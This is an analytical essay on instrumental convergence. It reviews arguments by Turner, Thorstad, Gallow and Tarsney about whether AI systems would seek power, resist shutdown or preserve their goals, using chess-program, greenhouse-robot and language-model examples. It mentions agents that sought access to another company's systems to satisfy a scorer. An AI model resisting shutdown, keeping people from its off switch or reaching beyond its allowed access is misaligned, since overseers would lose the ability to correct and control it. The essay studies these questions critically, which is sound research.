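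Their theorems don't require independent draws. Thorstad presents the main ones as claims about all the ways of shuffling any given assignment of rewards to states. If one state gives access to everything another does, after relabelling, and more, then at least as many shuffles give the first state more power than the second as give it less. A similar result holds for which action is optimal, provided that the agent can reach the states each action leads to only by taking that action. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the right, enter a slightly more restrictive room on the left, or shut down for ever. Most reward functions, in this sense, favour right over left and left over shutting down.

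Thorstad objects that the result depends on how we draw the diagram. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and can never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. In the small case, if X becomes three states in which the agent counts white, brown and black sheep, the first action is optimal three times in five. Either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that these states are nearly the same and value them nearly equally. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but says that accepting it means giving up the counting argument, because we can no longer predict much about the agent's choice from the number of states.

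A defender could keep the counting argument by counting only differences that a goal might plausibly depend on. There may be many such differences among the futures in which a capable machine keeps running, and few among those in which it only counts sheep. But deciding which differences to include again requires a judgement about what counts as an outcome, which the theorem doesn't supply.

### What happens with histories

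The choice of outcomes matters even more when utility can depend on everything the system does. Suppose a machine makes two button presses, each either left or right. If it presses left first, it ends up in room X whatever it presses next. If it presses right first, its second press determines whether it ends up in room Y or Z.

| What utility depends on | Possible outcomes | Outcomes that begin with right | Chance that right is the best first press |
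|---|---|---|---|
| The final room | X, Y, Z | Y, Z | 2/3 |
| The sequence of presses | left-left, left-right, right-left, right-right | right-left, right-right | 1/2 |

If we draw a utility at random for each sequence of button presses, the machine is as likely to prefer left as right, and the bias towards the larger set of rooms disappears. With ten presses, 512 of the 1,024 sequences begin with left and 512 begin with right.

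This depends on the machine still having two buttons to press in room X. If pressing left switched the machine off and ended its choices, one sequence would begin with left and two with right, and the two-thirds bias would return. With ten presses, right would be the best first press 512 times in 513. The bias disappears only if we count a switched-off machine as still choosing actions that have no effect.

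Turner agreed that drawing utilities over whole histories might not lead to instrumental convergence, but he pointed out that the reward functions people write are much simpler. They usually add up rewards from each step, based on what the system observes, so a system that keeps running can repeat whatever earns reward. He thought a larger share of these goals than of utilities drawn over whole histories would favour gaining power. That is plausible, but it makes the conclusion depend on how people build AI.

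### Gallow's three biases

Gallow also draws goals at random, but allows them to depend on the agent's own choices. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assumes that we expect every possible world to satisfy her desires equally well. He also assumes that we are as likely to overestimate as to underestimate how well a world satisfies them, and that we learn nothing about her desires for one world from her desires for another. Under these assumptions, in any single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, however much power either would bring her. He finds three biases in more complicated choices.

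One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. It appears when Sia has at least three acts to choose from and we draw her utilities from the same bell curve. Suppose one act guarantees a single outcome, and each of two others has an even chance of producing either of two outcomes of its own. Averaging two utilities pulls the result towards the middle, so each of these two acts is less likely than the first to be the best or the worst. The first is best about 37% of the time, and each of the others about 32%. Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources or technology generally leaves less to chance, and Sia might find her future choices harder to foresee if she improved her own mind.

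Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose that if she keeps them, she can choose between prizes a and b, and if she changes them, she will certainly choose a. She can then keep her desires and get a, keep them and get b, or change them and get a. If we draw the utilities of these three results in the same way, each is equally likely to be the best, so keeping her desires is best two times in three. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but it has exceptions. For example, an agent that wants to press the left button as often as possible should press it even if each press changes what it wants, provided that the new desire will make it press the left button more.

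The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are 100 prizes and their utilities are drawn from the same distribution, the first prize is the best only 1% of the time, so she almost always waits. This resembles Turner's result. It holds even if Sia cares about how she gets a prize, because waiting leads to more possible outcomes than taking the first prize.

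But Gallow shows that a bias towards options that lead to more choices can favour dangerous options. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, up to a total of three choices. Her possible plans are to take the safe option immediately, after one round, after two rounds, or never. If each plan is equally likely, there is a 75% chance that she begins by playing roulette.

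All three results only compare how likely different acts are, so an act they favour may still be unlikely. Gallow also proves that if Sia has n possible acts and can care about which one she chooses, she chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default result of building superintelligence.

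### When power-seeking is a useful prediction

Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and describes each position it could be in by the set of lotteries it could bring about from there. One position gives more power than another if it offers the same lotteries and more. An agent with randomly drawn utilities is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, since it can always shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Such an agent would also accept some risk or loss to get there.

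Survival usually fits this pattern. A destroyed machine can do nothing more. A machine that survives can also do nothing, which leads to roughly the same lottery, but it has other options too. Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. It works because he defines utility over final outcomes, so a machine gains or loses nothing merely by avoiding destruction. If an agent can dislike seeking power for its own sake, we can't be certain what it will do. Tarsney thinks that without knowing its preferences, we have no more reason to expect such a dislike than an equally strong liking.

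Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and he proves that no ranking by power can settle every such case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With one kind of power, an agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. With the other kind, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
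|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agents want different kinds of power, so an observer who doesn't know which agent is choosing can't predict the choice by asking which option gives more power.

Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome could get almost exactly what it wants, whatever that is. Suppose an agent's best possible outcome has a utility of 1, a failed attempt to seize power has a utility of 0, and leaving things as they are has a utility of 0.6. The agent should make the attempt if the chance of failure is below 40%. If that last utility is 0.95 instead, the chance of failure must be below 5%. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a useful basis for prediction if AI systems will have a good chance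 of near-absolute power. It may have little predictive value if they live, as people do now, among many others who can resist them.

He also notes that one agent can gain power without another losing it. If four friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept any topping another suggested, each has complete power over the order. Agents are likely to take power from each other only when they want different things and won't defer.

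### From random goals to trained systems

Counting arguments treat a system's goal as a random draw, but training doesn't choose goals at random. Thorstad considers an agent that gives shutdown a reward of 3 and no other state a reward above 2, so it will shut itself down. If we swapped that 3 with the reward for a state in one of the rooms, the agent would enter the room instead, but it acts on the rewards it has. If training shuffled rewards among states at random, the agent could easily have come out otherwise, and a developer who trained many similar agents should expect most of them to avoid shutdown. But if she tests 1,000 versions and keeps only those that stop when somebody presses the shutdown button, most of the alternatives she could easily have ended up with will stop too, at least in conditions like those of the test.

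Richard Ngo made a related objection to Turner. The theorems describe optimal policies, but an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, so no real system will have one. A trained system acts on goals it learned during training, which may differ greatly from the reward function. Ngo suggested that, for all we know, neural networks easily learn rules about which actions to take but learn to pursue consequences only with difficulty. Almost any reward function might then produce a system that scores well without seeking power.

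Turner replied that an agent doesn't need to be optimal to see that it can usually do better by avoiding shutdown. If people can see this for most goals, a more intelligent agent can too. This answers the objection that real systems make mistakes, but not the objection that training may produce other kinds of goals. Turner later wrote that he had been wrong to disagree with Ngo about optimal policies. He still thought the theorems had interesting implications for utilities an agent uses in its own planning.

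*The Veto Variable* (2026) also avoids drawing goals at random. It argues directly from what a persistent agent needs, and treats people's ability to override a system as a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal is. It accepts Gallow's point that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size doesn't yield a prediction. The small case shows how much size matters. Suppose we draw the utilities of X, Y and Z uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the action that keeps Y and Z open now lowers the agent's utility by 0.2. The chance that this action is best falls from 67% to 47%, so most agents will no longer keep their options open, even though the incentive to do so still exists.

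### The chess program

The goal model already predicts chess programs well, so we can use them to test whether the subgoals follow. On Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument, a chess program has a reason to acquire more processors and to stop people from closing it, because it wins more games with more computing power and can't win once closed. Chess programs have played better than any human for decades, but one participant in the discussion of Shah's post noted that nobody had seen one kill other programs on its computer to get more resources for its game.

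We should not expect a chess program to try to acquire processors or prevent itself from being unplugged if its model of the world consists of a board, the pieces and the legal moves. It searches for sequences of legal moves that lead to checkmate. Neither the moves nor the positions in its model involve a computer, so its search can't find a plan that does.

On the board, the chess program pursues subgoals that serve many different plans. It protects its queen, moves its pieces to squares from which they have many moves, and keeps its king safe, often long before it has found a particular checkmate. An observer who knew only the rules and the goal could predict much of this by working out what helps to win. So the chess program doesn't refute instrumental convergence, but it shows that the argument applies only to what the system's model of the world includes.

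A program could nevertheless acquire a habit that looks like seeking resources. Another participant described how this might happen in a chess program that learns from its own games, as AlphaZero does. If the program fills the computer's memory with positions it is considering, the operating system may close other programs to free some. The chess program can then examine more positions and win more often. Training would strengthen whatever search pattern had led to this, such as searching very widely early in the game, so the program would in effect learn to close other programs without representing them at all.

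That example is hypothetical, but it shows that a system can behave in ways that gain a resource without knowing about it. Such a habit is more limited than a plan, though. If an engineer set a fixed memory limit, the program would keep searching widely for a while without gaining any more memory, whereas a system with knowledge of computers and a goal of getting more memory might look for a way to lift the limit.

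Shah made a similar point with Google Maps, which plans routes well but doesn't pursue any of the usual subgoals. Vanessa Kosoy answered that Google Maps works entirely within a model that people gave it. She argued that a generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world, and that any sufficiently sophisticated model implies that power and survival are useful. That is a good reason to expect such a system to know that staying on is useful for most goals. Whether it acts on that knowledge depends on its goals and on whether it carries out plans or only proposes them. Kosoy thought it made little difference if the system only proposes plans, because a person who blindly follows a plan she can't understand becomes an extension of the system that made it.

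### What the step requires

We can expect a system to have an incentive to protect itself or gather resources when three conditions hold. The goal model must still predict the system's behaviour accurately in situations where it could do these things, the system must have beliefs about shutdown and resources, and its utility must depend on something that they affect. The chess program fails the second condition. Even when all three hold, the disadvantages of acting or another goal may outweigh the incentive.

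Fernandez's criterion can hold without any of the three, because a system's behaviour in one narrow setting can be enough to make a maximiser the best model of it. If we also know that the system is highly optimised, we have more evidence, but how much more depends on what the optimisation process tested. Suppose a company trains a greenhouse robot in thousands of simulated runs, varying the layout and scoring each run by the number of plants the robot has watered by evening. A robot whose battery runs out at noon scores about half as much as one that recharges.

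The company can expect this training to produce a robot that looks after its battery. The battery affects the score, the robot has to track its charge to do well, and the varied layouts favour robots that can find a charger in a new place. For the battery, then, optimisation has supplied all three conditions, so the robot will seek a resource and try to stay in operation.

The off switch is different if nobody ever used it in the simulation. A robot that ignores people who reach for the switch and one that moves out of their way would have scored the same, so the training gives no direct evidence about which one the company has. The robot also had no need to learn what the switch does. If it came to value watered plants and later learned about the switch elsewhere, it would have a reason to keep people away from the switch, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will acquire either that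 value or that knowledge.

More training could make the robot either avoid being switched off or allow it. If people in the simulation sometimes switched the robot off and it lost points for the plants it then failed to water, training would favour robots that avoid people. If the company instead gave full marks to any robot that let itself be switched off, training would favour robots that allow it, although they might learn to do so only in situations like those in the simulation.

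The form of the score also affects whether a robot gains by staying on. Suppose the company scores the percentage of visited plants that the robot waters correctly, instead of the number. A robot that has watered 98 of its first 100 plants correctly by noon scores 98% whether somebody switches it off then or it continues with the same accuracy all afternoon. A robot that pursued only this percentage would therefore gain nothing by staying on. Both scores reward good watering, so someone watching a robot on an ordinary day might be unable to tell which score it had learned to pursue.

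Language models are more likely than the greenhouse robot to have the relevant beliefs. They learn from text on nearly every subject, including computers, money and how machines are shut down, even if their later training doesn't require it. Developers also train them to complete long tasks, and a model that stops halfway usually fails. This gives some reason to expect a model to keep itself running until it finishes, and to look for access or computing power that would help. In the Hugging Face attack, agents sought access to another company's systems to satisfy a scorer. But a model whose goals are limited to its current task has no reason to keep itself running afterwards. We would need evidence that its goals extend beyond the task to expect it to resist being replaced next month.

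*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as conditional and tests how training affects it, using versions of the language model OLMo-3 saved at different stages. RLVR is reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Each version is given six kinds of task based on the standard subgoals. A second model rates how far each response shows instrumental reasoning, from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off for counting the response as instrumental. This can show whether a model becomes more likely to write reasoning about avoiding shutdown or gaining resources as training continues. Testing whether it would also act on that reasoning would require giving it a real opportunity and varying what it stood to gain. For example, a model that protects itself in order to finish a task should stop doing so once someone else has finished it.
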